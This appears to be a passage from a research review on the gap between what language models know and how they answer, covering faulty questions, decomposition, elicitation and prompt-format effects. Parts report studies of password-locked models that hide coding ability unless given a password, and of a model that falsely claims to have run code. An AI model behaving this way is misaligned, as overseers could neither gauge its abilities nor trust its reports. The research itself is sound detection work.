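*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that have no valid answer as written, unlike ambiguous questions, which have a good answer for each reading. About 100 students contributed science questions containing natural errors, such as contradictions, false premises and missing information. Two annotators reviewed each question, and the test set has 1,000 that both considered unsolvable, spread evenly over eight disciplines.

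One question gives a classifier's results on balanced yes/no data as 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall, and asks for the F1 score. These numbers can't all be right. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, 85% recall means the classifier finds 85 of the positives. At 90% precision, it also flags about 9 negatives by mistake. It therefore gets about 176 of the 200 cases right, which is 88% accuracy, not 95%. GPT-4 calculated an F1 score of 0.874 when given only the question, but pointed out the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

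Ahn and colleagues used different prompts to measure whether a model recognises a faulty question and whether it acts on that knowledge. The plain prompt only asks for an answer. The explicit prompt asks whether the question has an issue that prevents a valid answer, and why. An intermediate prompt asks for an answer but tells the model to say so if a problem with the question prevents one. When asked to answer, a model succeeds only if it points out the fault and doesn't then answer as if the fault weren't there.

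| Model | Explicit prompt | Plain prompt | With a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0% | 10.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2% | 10.2% | 27.8% |

To find out why models answer anyway, Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which the model had identified the fault only under the explicit prompt. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. For example, it subtracted and added hundreds of club cards, although a standard deck has 13. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. In about 12%, it gave a generic but helpful-sounding reply to a question too confused to answer.

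Some of these replies are more reasonable than the scoring suggests. The F1 score depends only on precision and recall, so 0.874 is the right result if the accuracy figure is a typo. An ideal reply would give that result and mention the contradiction, but it could fail under a strict reading of the scoring rule.

### Training a model to choose before it answers

Ahn and colleagues argue that ordinary generation mixes up two decisions. As the model writes its first words, it is already answering, without having decided whether it should. Their method, DeIllusionLLM, makes that decision a separate step:

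1. They give Qwen2.5-72B each of 14,408 training questions twice, once with the plain prompt and once with the explicit one.
2. They put a marker for "answer" before each plain reply, and a marker for "diagnose" before each explicit one.
3. They fine-tune the same model to produce the marker and then the reply, given only the question.
4. In use, the model first generates one of the markers, then continues with an answer or a diagnosis.

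In ordinary training, the marker would be one token among hundreds and would have little influence on the loss. The method therefore gives it a term of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of the $N$ tokens in the reply. Diagnoses have a weight of 1 and answers a weight of 0.6.

With the plain prompt, training raised the model's success rate on the faulty questions from 10.8% to 67.8%. Qwen2.5-72B had recognised 95% of them when asked explicitly, so training closed about two-thirds of the gap. A version trained on GPT-4's replies reached only 42.7%. The larger gain came from training on Qwen's own replies, so it can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

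It could partly come from a general tendency to object. At least one annotator had called each training question faulty, and every question appears with both markers, so the data never show when to answer and when to diagnose. With these weights, the marker loss is lowest if the model chooses "diagnose" with probability $1/(1+0.6)$, or 62.5%, on every training question.

The self-trained model's accuracy hardly changed on two ordinary benchmarks. It went from 34.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from about 43% to 42% on a set of questions about causation. Ahn and colleagues also counted diagnostic replies from the version trained on GPT-4's replies. These made up about 13% of its replies on the causation questions and none on GPQA. These results are only partly reassuring, because the benchmarks are multiple-choice and 90% of the faulty questions are open-ended. The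 model may be responding to the format rather than to whether the question is sound. A better test would use sound, open-ended science questions that resemble the faulty ones.

### A missing habit or a helpful hint

Models might answer faulty questions because training never rewarded them for objecting. Su and Cardie favour this explanation, arguing that human raters prefer replies that look helpful and that models learn to give them. *ProactBench* (2026), which studied unrequested help, offers similar evidence. It compared 16 models, found that one gap between them seemed to reflect their tendencies as well as their abilities, and suggests post-training as a cause. Neither study changed the rewards to see whether the behaviour changed, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

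The other possibility is that asking a model whether a question has a problem gives it the crucial hint that there might be one. Even the mild hint in Ahn and colleagues' middle prompt closed 14% to 35% of the gap, depending on the model.

A hint can help in two ways. It may direct the model to a check that it can carry out but normally skips. In that case the model is using its own knowledge, because the prompt doesn't include the fact that a deck has 13 clubs. Or the hint may just make the model more likely to answer "yes, there is a problem", which requires no knowledge.

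The false-alarm rate on sound questions can separate these. Ahn and colleagues used the explicit prompt only on faulty questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%. Suppose we mix faulty and sound questions equally, and let $f$ be the share of sound questions that Qwen2.5-72B calls faulty. Its accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.95 + (1 - f)}{2}$$

The published result is compatible with an $f$ of either 5% or 68%. If $f$ is 5%, the accuracy is 95%, and the model can clearly tell good questions from bad ones. If $f$ is 68%, roughly the rate at which the smaller Qwen2.5-14B called unambiguous questions ambiguous, the accuracy falls to 63.5%.

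The false-alarm rate also determines whether a model should act on its judgement that a question is ambiguous. Suppose one question in ten is ambiguous and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asks for clarification whenever it judges a question ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on 55 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 274 of the 900 clear ones. About five in six of these requests would be unnecessary, and many users would find that more annoying than an occasional wrong guess.

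For ambiguous questions, much of the apparent gap between what models recognise and how they answer comes from counting unreliable verdicts as knowledge. The evidence for a real gap is stronger for faulty science questions, because the models' explanations often identify a specific error, but the size of that gap is unknown without the rate at which models call sound questions faulty. Neither study included models trained to reason at length, which may have a smaller gap, since written reasoning closed much of it in the card puzzles.

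### How little training can surface an ability

Training on 14,408 questions could teach a model a lot, so DeIllusionLLM's success is only weak evidence that the model had the ability before training. A large effect from a much smaller change is harder to explain as new learning.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by limiting how much of the model can change. The experimenters choose a number of parameters at random, freeze all the others and train the model on a task. They repeat this with different numbers of parameters, and compare the results with the untrained model and one whose parameters were all free to change:

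$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_k - A_0}{A_{\text{full}} - A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is performance before training, $A_k$ is performance after training $k$ parameters, and $A_{\text{full}}$ is performance after full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, reaching 60% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters can be enough to recover half, but recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

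One hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Their positions are chosen at random, so they add no information about the task. This leaves very little room to store a new method for solving problems, so most of what the model needs must already be in the frozen parameters. The trained parameters make the model more likely to use it.

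Donoway and colleagues explain how so little information can have such a large effect. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". Identifying the right one of $m$ equally likely ways of responding takes only $\log_2 m$ bits, or about ten bits for a thousand ways. One well-chosen example may provide that much information, but learning to add would take far more.

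They also tested this idea directly. Teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in a different notation, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, likewise found that a single example can sometimes be enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance, and used controlled experiments to link this to prior knowledge.

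However, a small change that appears to unlock an ability may only unlock an answer format. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers (26 bytes), each of which adjusts many of the model's weights at once. But the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the model before this training, taken from another evaluation. Measured from that score, the gain is about 3 points rather than 15, so the 76% is probably low in large part because of the prompt or the scoring.

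Gains on harder problems are more convincing. In the second evaluation, training 13 parameters raised the model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar results, and Qwen's training data may have included similar problems.

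The type of training mattered too. Morris and colleagues got their large gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct solutions. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% on GSM8K. Worked solutions contain many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and 13 numbers can't store them all. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes this approach further by giving random rewards. These carry no information about which answers are correct, so any knowledge the model shows afterwards can't have come from them.

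Experimenters can also check these methods on an ability they know is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poor code unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). Training it on a few demonstrations of good code restored most of its original ability without the password. Small amounts of training do less when the ability is weaker to begin with. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 examples of written reasoning substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

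Asking for clarification is slightly different, because any of these models can write a clarifying question and the issue is whether it tends to. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use restricted training to look for such tendencies. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of falsely claiming to have run code, which an earlier search had shown it sometimes does. They also trained it on lashing out angrily and on recommending hard drugs, which the search had never triggered. The training used an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. When only 5% of the adapter's parameters could change, false claims reached 64% of their level when all of them could, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

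Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method gives false positives or misses a tendency, but their use of control behaviours would suit the study of the know-act gap well. If models needed far less training to learn to question faulty premises than to learn other behaviours they rarely show, that would be good evidence that they already had the tendency.

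## Multi-step questions: what splitting them up adds

"Who was US president when Elvis Presley was born?" is a two-step question. The first step gives a year, 1935, and the second gives the president in that year, Franklin D. Roosevelt. Each step is an auxiliary task, but the model can't start the second until it has an answer to the first. A model can get both steps right when asked about them separately and still get the whole question wrong. The *compositionality gap* measures how often this happens:

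$$\text{gap} = P(\text{whole question wrong} \mid \text{every step right when asked alone})$$

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics, and the gap persisted up to the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Their remedy, *self-ask*, is a prompt with worked examples that lead the model to write and answer a follow-up question before answering the original.

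### The gap in newer models

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author and the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. For Llama 3 models, which had to answer immediately, the gap was 72% at 1 billion parameters and 39% at 405 billion. The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

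Larger models from 2026 still have the gap when they can't reason in writing. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in 15 open models and asked them questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They kept only questions for which the model knew every fact. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models they highlight answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

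The same models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, with invented names so that memory couldn't help. They can therefore follow a short chain of facts in front of them, and have trouble when they must recall the facts as well. (Having the information in the prompt isn't always enough. Given a random network as a list of connections, the models could name a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time.)

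Some of the measured gap comes from unreliable knowledge, because a model can get a step right once by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly under several phrasings. This stricter test removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed with a single correct answer per step. Measured failure rates fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and most of the gap remained.

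The questions involve comparing historical dates, for example ranking four events from earliest to latest. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B solved 23 of 32 questions that it had failed despite knowing the facts. The sample is small, but the result agrees with those for o4-mini. Reasoning models can still link facts badly, and they can also add needless steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found such steps in 60% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on one type of question.

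### Why two known facts may not combine

Experiments on small models suggest that a model can learn a fact without being able to use it as the second step of a chain. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models the size of GPT-2 on biographies of invented people. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" Adding two-step statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%.

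Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined an eight-layer model to find the cause. The model had computed the answer to the first step by about the fifth layer. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but training on single facts hadn't prepared them for this, because the lower layers look up the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues got around this by running the same layers twice, so that the lower layers could also look up the second fact.

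Written reasoning may help large models for the same reason. Once a model has written "1935", it processes that year from the first layer, and finding the president becomes a single-fact question. This is an inference from small models, and large ones do sometimes combine facts without writing anything. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

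### Three ways to ask the same question

If a model's difficulty is in organising the steps, giving it the steps should help. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this on 1,433 questions from six datasets, without letting the models search for information. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its plan has three sub-questions, which ask for the founding members, their capitals, and the northernmost of those capitals. They compared three conditions:

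- **Direct:** the model gets only the original question.
- **Assistive:** the model gets the whole plan and answers every sub-question in one reply.
- **Incremental:** the model gets each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in. It doesn't see the original question or the rest of the plan while answering a sub-question.

Madhwal and colleagues checked every plan by hand, so a bad plan can't explain a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the six datasets, calculated from their results:

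| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with assistive | Change with incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting the question helped the open models a lot and the closed ones hardly at all. The plans contain no facts about the answer, so the open models must have had knowledge they weren't using in the direct condition. But the plans show how to solve the problem, and the assistive prompt includes a few worked examples, so some of the gain comes from the people and models that wrote the prompts.

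Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to organise the steps themselves. Differences in written reasoning could also produce this pattern. The direct prompt told models to return only a final answer, but GPT-5.1 still used its built-in reasoning at medium effort. An open model that followed the instruction could write out the steps only when it was given a plan. The open models were never tested reasoning step by step without a plan, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the plan from the benefit of writing out intermediate answers.

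### Missing organisation or a shortcut

An average effect near zero can hide both gains and losses. Madhwal and colleagues looked at cases where the direct and decomposed answers disagreed. For GPT-5.1, splitting the question corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 17.6%. In the other 67.1%, both answers were wrong. They attribute these cases to missing knowledge, which splitting a question cannot supply.

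They explain the corrections as cases where the model had the facts but didn't organise them. One question was how many more career home runs the baseball player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in the major leagues. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142. With the plan, it identified Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, recalled totals of 660 and 141, and subtracted them to get the correct answer, 519.

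When splitting a question turns a right answer into a wrong one, the researchers suspect that the model had originally reached the right answer by a shortcut, without knowing the intermediate facts. Asked directly when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date, 5 August 1948. With a plan that split the question into steps, it named Keith Parkinson as the artist instead of Larry Elmore, and gave Parkinson's birthday.

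The model is very unlikely to have guessed Elmore's exact birthday, so it must have had some information linking him to the book. It may have associated the book with the date without identifying him. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of such direct associations in Llama 3 3B. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name in its hidden states. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite did appear in its hidden states.

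But failing a sub-question doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gave Gemma-3-27B two documents, often in different languages, and kept only questions that needed both. The model got the first sub-question wrong in up to 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. The first document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' measured influence on these answers. The model apparently used information that it couldn't state when asked.

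A simpler possibility is that the model answers the same sub-question differently from one attempt to the next. Gemini might have recalled Elmore in the direct run and Parkinson in the other. Repeating the sub-question many times would help distinguish an unstable memory from a shortcut.

### How errors build up

Even when a model knows most of the facts, a long chain gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose a question has three steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It gets all three right

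$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. If the model answers the original question correctly 80% of the time, splitting it makes the result worse. To match 80%, each step would have to be right about 93% of the time, since $0.8^{1/3} \approx 0.928$.

The 73% is an illustration rather than a prediction, because it assumes that errors are independent, and on real questions they aren't. If the model fails on obscure topics and gets every step right on familiar ones, it could complete the whole chain up to 90% of the time. A wrong step can also lead to the right answer by luck, for example when the model picks the wrong person but both people were born in the same city.

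The incremental condition is especially prone to this problem because the model can't check an intermediate answer against the original question. This may be why GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 to 4 points in that condition but held steady when they could see the whole plan.

### Supplying the missing facts

If missing knowledge causes most of the remaining errors, providing the facts should fix them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* with 1,500 problems, split equally among questions about recent Wikidata facts, programming tasks and mathematics. They first asked each model ten times about each fact a problem required. If the correct answer wasn't the most common response, they counted the fact as unknown and added it to the prompt.

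The evaluation uses three measures. *Answer Pass* measures whether the final answer is correct, *Full Knowledge Entailment* measures whether the written reasoning contains every required fact, and *Holistic Pass* requires both.

| Model and task | Answer Pass, before → after adding facts | Holistic Pass, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Wikidata | 17.1% → 90.9% | 4.5% → 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Wikidata | 49.8% → 93.7% | 22.9% → 70.8% |
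| Llama 3.2 11B, Wikidata | 32.6% → 34.0% | 12.5% → 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, programming | 48.0% → 49.2% | 35.9% → 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, mathematics | 94.0% → 98.7% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

On the Wikidata questions, the facts helped the Qwen3 models and GPT-4.1-mini enormously but the Llama models barely. The results are more mixed than Feng and colleagues suggest when they emphasise how little the facts helped. They also say that the facts sometimes did harm, but when the facts were simply added to the prompt, every drop in Answer Pass was small enough to be noise.

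The clearest failures to use the facts are in programming. The reasoning model o4-mini included every required fact in 77.0% of its solutions, but only 40.6% of all its solutions included every fact and worked. So nearly half of the solutions with all the right facts failed, presumably because a program needs more than correct facts about the functions it calls.

Holistic Pass can make a model look worse than it is, because it penalises correct answers whose explanations are incomplete. When Qwen3-1.7B used its longer reasoning mode on the mathematics problems, its Answer Pass rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, but its Holistic Pass fell from 49.2% to 7.1%. The model solved more problems but left more of the required facts out of the reasoning that Feng and colleagues scored.

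Irrelevant facts can also lower accuracy. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen3-1.7B's Holistic Pass on Wikidata fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Splitting the question didn't solve the problem of finding the right fact. MeLLo, which splits a question and retrieves a stored fact for each part, gave Qwen3-8B an Answer Pass of 27.8%, compared with 91.6% when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

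Feng and colleagues also traced where the reasoning first left out or contradicted a required fact. Across the three kinds of task, these first failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, and later failures made up another 7.6% to 32.2%. This fits the idea that one mistake tends to cause others later in the chain, although some problems may have been too hard from the start.

### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

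Splitting a question can show when the strongest models' answers are unreliable, even though it doesn't make those models more accurate. A model that knows the facts should reach the same answer whether or not the question is split, while guesses are more likely to differ. Madhwal and colleagues therefore ask the question directly, ask it again with the plan, and reply "I don't know" if the answers conflict. This rule needs no labelled examples, unlike a classifier fitted to a model's answers.

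GPT-5.1's results on FRAMES, a set of 293 questions, show what this does in practice. These counts are approximate, worked out from the published percentages:

| | Answers agree | Answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 192 | 20 |
| Direct answer wrong | 40 | 41 |

The rule discards about half of the wrong answers and about a tenth of the right ones, so accuracy rises from 72% to about 83% on the questions the model still answers.

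For a signal with only two values, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of right answers it keeps. Here that is about 0.71. The next table compares the rule with asking the model whether it is sure, and with abstaining if either method gives a warning:

| GPT-5.1, AUROC | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
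| CRAG | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| FRAMES | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Disagreement does better than asking the model whether it is sure on four of the six datasets. On CRAG, disagreement catches only 40% of GPT-5.1's errors, because the model often gives the same wrong answer both ways. Asking catches some of these errors, so the two methods work well together. For Llama 3.3 70B, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for asking.

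Madhwal and colleagues also report high F1 scores for weak models, but these provide little evidence that the rule works. Qwen3-8B answers only 12.2% of Bamboogle questions correctly when asked directly, so refusing every question would give an F1 score of about 0.93 for detecting errors, the same as the disagreement rule. The rule's AUROC of 0.82 is better evidence, since refusing every question would score 0.5.

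The disagreement rule uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, so repeated sampling is a fair comparison. Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers and counted how many agreed, which used 6.5 times as many tokens as one direct answer. On average over three datasets, the disagreement rule had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling for Llama 3.3 70B (0.81 against 0.65) and for two Qwen3 models. Repeated sampling did slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76 against 0.73), the only closed model in this comparison. It also works without a plan, while the disagreement rule needs a good one. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the plans itself, 103 of the 120 that Madhwal and colleagues checked were valid.

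## Asking the same question in easier forms and combining the answers

Madhwal and colleagues asked a model the same question in two forms and had it abstain when the answers conflicted. An aggregator can also combine the replies to several forms of one question into a single answer. Every reply is then a signal about the target itself, unlike the answers to a checklist, which cover different properties of the input. The forms differ mainly in how easy they are for the model.

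Arora, Narayan and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind in *Ask Me Anything* (2022). They designed it mostly for *base models*, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to follow instructions. Few people now use such models directly, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method separates putting the question in an easier format from improving the vote over the answers, which later work often mixes.

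### Turning a claim into a question

In several standard tests, a model reads a passage and decides whether a claim about it is true. Prompts of the time often gave the claim and then "True or False?" GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, did much better when the same content came as an ordinary question. CommitmentBank and RTE test claims about a passage, and Winograd tests what a pronoun refers to:

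| Prompt format, GPT-J | CommitmentBank | RTE | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ("True or False?") | 22.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| Restricted, with calibration | 58.9% | 59.2% | – |
| Ordinary question | 83.3% | 62.0% | 69.2% |

*Calibration* corrects for a model's tendency to favour one answer word regardless of the input. On its own, it recovers 60% of the gain on CommitmentBank and about 70% of the gain on RTE. Much of the poor performance with the restricted format therefore came from bias toward particular answer words rather than a failure to understand the passage.

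Arora and colleagues trace the difference to the training text. In a 2% sample of the Pile, GPT-J's training data, they found 222 "true or false" instructions, 378,379 yes-or-no questions and 639,573 questions beginning with words like "who" or "where". Their search patterns were crude and the counts don't prove causation, but they fit the idea that abilities stay tied to the formats in which the model learned them.

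The model rewrites each input because doing this by hand would take too long. Suppose the passage is "John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park with his family at the theater" and the claim is "John went to the park".

1. The first prompt shows a few claims rewritten as questions, followed by the new claim. The model writes "Did John go to the park?"
2. The second prompt shows a few answered questions, followed by the passage and the model's own question. The model answers "No", which counts as a vote that the claim is false.
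3. Other chains use different examples or another style of question. One might produce "Where did John go?" and the answer "the theater", which is also a vote against the claim. Another might trip over the word "Park" and vote for it.
4. An aggregator combines the votes of three to six such chains.

In some tasks, the model's answer to an open question may not match any permitted label, so the model is prompted again to map its answer to one. For example, it might say a document is about a "journal" when the labels include "written work" but not "journal".

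### What the easier format gained

The baseline was *few-shot prompting*, with three solved examples in the prompt in the usual format. Over seven tasks and models from four families, the average single chain beat this baseline by 10.2 percentage points before any voting, so the gain reflects the effect of the format alone. It was 11 to 12 points in the three families of base models but only 2.9 points for T0, a model that had already trained on a wide range of written prompts.

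With voting added, GPT-J matched or beat the published few-shot results of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. Six of those wins were by a point or less. GPT-J averaged 63.9% over the 20 benchmarks and GPT-3 averaged 63.0%, but GPT-3 is slightly ahead without one set of Amazon product reviews, on which it scored 41.9% and GPT-J scored 68.2%. GPT-3 was also tested only with the old formats, though with up to 70 solved examples, so the comparison shows how much ability a poor format can hide, not that the two models are equally able.

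The method failed mostly where the passage didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts, GPT-J reached 19.6% and GPT-3 29.9%. Asked for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*, GPT-J said Fido instead of Spike, and no rewording will supply a name the model never learned. It also gave answers outside the permitted categories, and lost track of long passages and complex sentences. (One of the listed errors looks correct. The model said that the Patriots scored first in a football game, and the passage describes their field goal making it 3–0, but the answer key has the Dolphins.)

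### Why format matters more for small models

Psychologists who study children have long worried about *task demands*, the parts of a test unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, an infant may look towards a named object months before it can say the object's name. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

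One comparison tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The undemanding method measures the probability that the model gives to the right word. The demanding method first asks the model "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" and then measures the same probability. Both need the same prediction, but the second also requires the model to understand a question about its predictions. Another comparison uses number puzzles. In one method the model writes out the solution, and in the other the researchers check which of several listed solutions the model gives the highest probability.

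The undemanding methods generally gave better results, and the difference shrank as models grew. The effect of model size on this difference was statistically significant in three of four domains, all except trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The difference also shrank during training in OLMo 7B, the only model followed through training. A small model can therefore fail a test because of the wording even when it has much of the ability being tested.

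Hu and Frank's "forced choice", one of their easier methods, differs from the restricted format that was so hard for GPT-J, despite the similar name. In forced choice, the researchers compare the probabilities of the options, so the model has no instruction to interpret. A prompt ending in "True or False?" requires the model to understand the instruction and then produce the right word.

Results for GPT-3 fit this account. Arora and colleagues noticed that going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters improved its scores proportionally much more on restricted formats than on open ones, so the larger model had less to gain from an easier format. With their own chains, however, the benefit rose with model size before levelling off. The model has to be able to rewrite a claim as a question, and models that were better at writing and answering questions gained more. The smallest models may therefore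 be the least able to produce an easier format, even if they need it most.

Within a narrow range, size is also a poor guide to how much a model's results depend on the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave ten instruction-trained models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters the same test items under four kinds of prompt. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 8 for Phi-4-mini and 50 for the larger Mistral-7B. Size did not reliably predict the gap on any of five benchmarks.

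Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from the scoring. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for written reasoning but had a program grade only the first character of each reply, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by 72% to 88%. Grading the same replies properly recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

### How much the voting adds

To separate the effect of combining answers from the effect of the question format, Arora and colleagues also combined the answers from three ordinary few-shot prompts, without turning anything into a question. They compared two ways of combining the answers, a majority vote and a label model, neither of which needs labelled examples.

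| GPT-J accuracy | CommitmentBank | RTE | Winograd | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One few-shot prompt, on average | 23.8% | 53.5% | 46.2% | 70.3% |
| Majority vote of three | 17.9% | 53.1% | 38.5% | 70.7% |
| Label model on the same three | 50.0% | 54.2% | 38.5% | 75.0% |
| Question chains with label model | 83.9% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 86.4% |

Voting over poor prompts helped little and sometimes made results worse, because the prompts tended to fail together. Voting over the question chains worked better. On 13 tasks, a majority vote beat the average chain by about 2 points. This excludes two tasks where chains could abstain, because abstentions lower the single-chain average. Replacing the majority vote with the label model added another 1.0 points on average over all 15 tasks with this comparison. Without RTE, where it added 9 points, the average gain was only 0.4.

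With five outputs each, the question chains scored 75.1% on RTE, while self-consistency, which takes a vote over repeated chains of thought, scored 47.3%. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the result. However, self-consistency was a weak baseline here, because written reasoning brings little benefit in models as small as GPT-J.

### Estimating reliability without labels

It may seem impossible to grade sources without an answer key, but their agreements contain enough information if the sources err independently. Let the truth $y$ be +1 or −1, with both equally common, and let $s_i$ be the vote of source $i$, coded in the same way. If the source is right with probability $p_i$, then $s_i y$ is +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

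$$a_i = E[s_i y] = p_i - (1 - p_i) = 2p_i - 1$$

A source that guesses has $a = 0$ and a perfect one has $a = 1$. Nobody can observe $s_i y$ without knowing $y$, but anyone can multiply two votes together. Since $y^2 = 1$,

$$s_i s_j = (s_i y)(s_j y)$$

Now assume that the sources are independent given the truth, and that each is equally accurate on both classes. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

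$$E_{ij} = E[s_i s_j] = a_i a_j$$

Three sources give three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third cancels everything except the first source:

$$\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}} = \frac{a_1 a_2 \cdot a_1 a_3}{a_2 a_3} = a_1^2, \qquad a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so that $a$ is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The observed products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which means that the pairs agree 62%, 56% and 54% of the time. From these alone,

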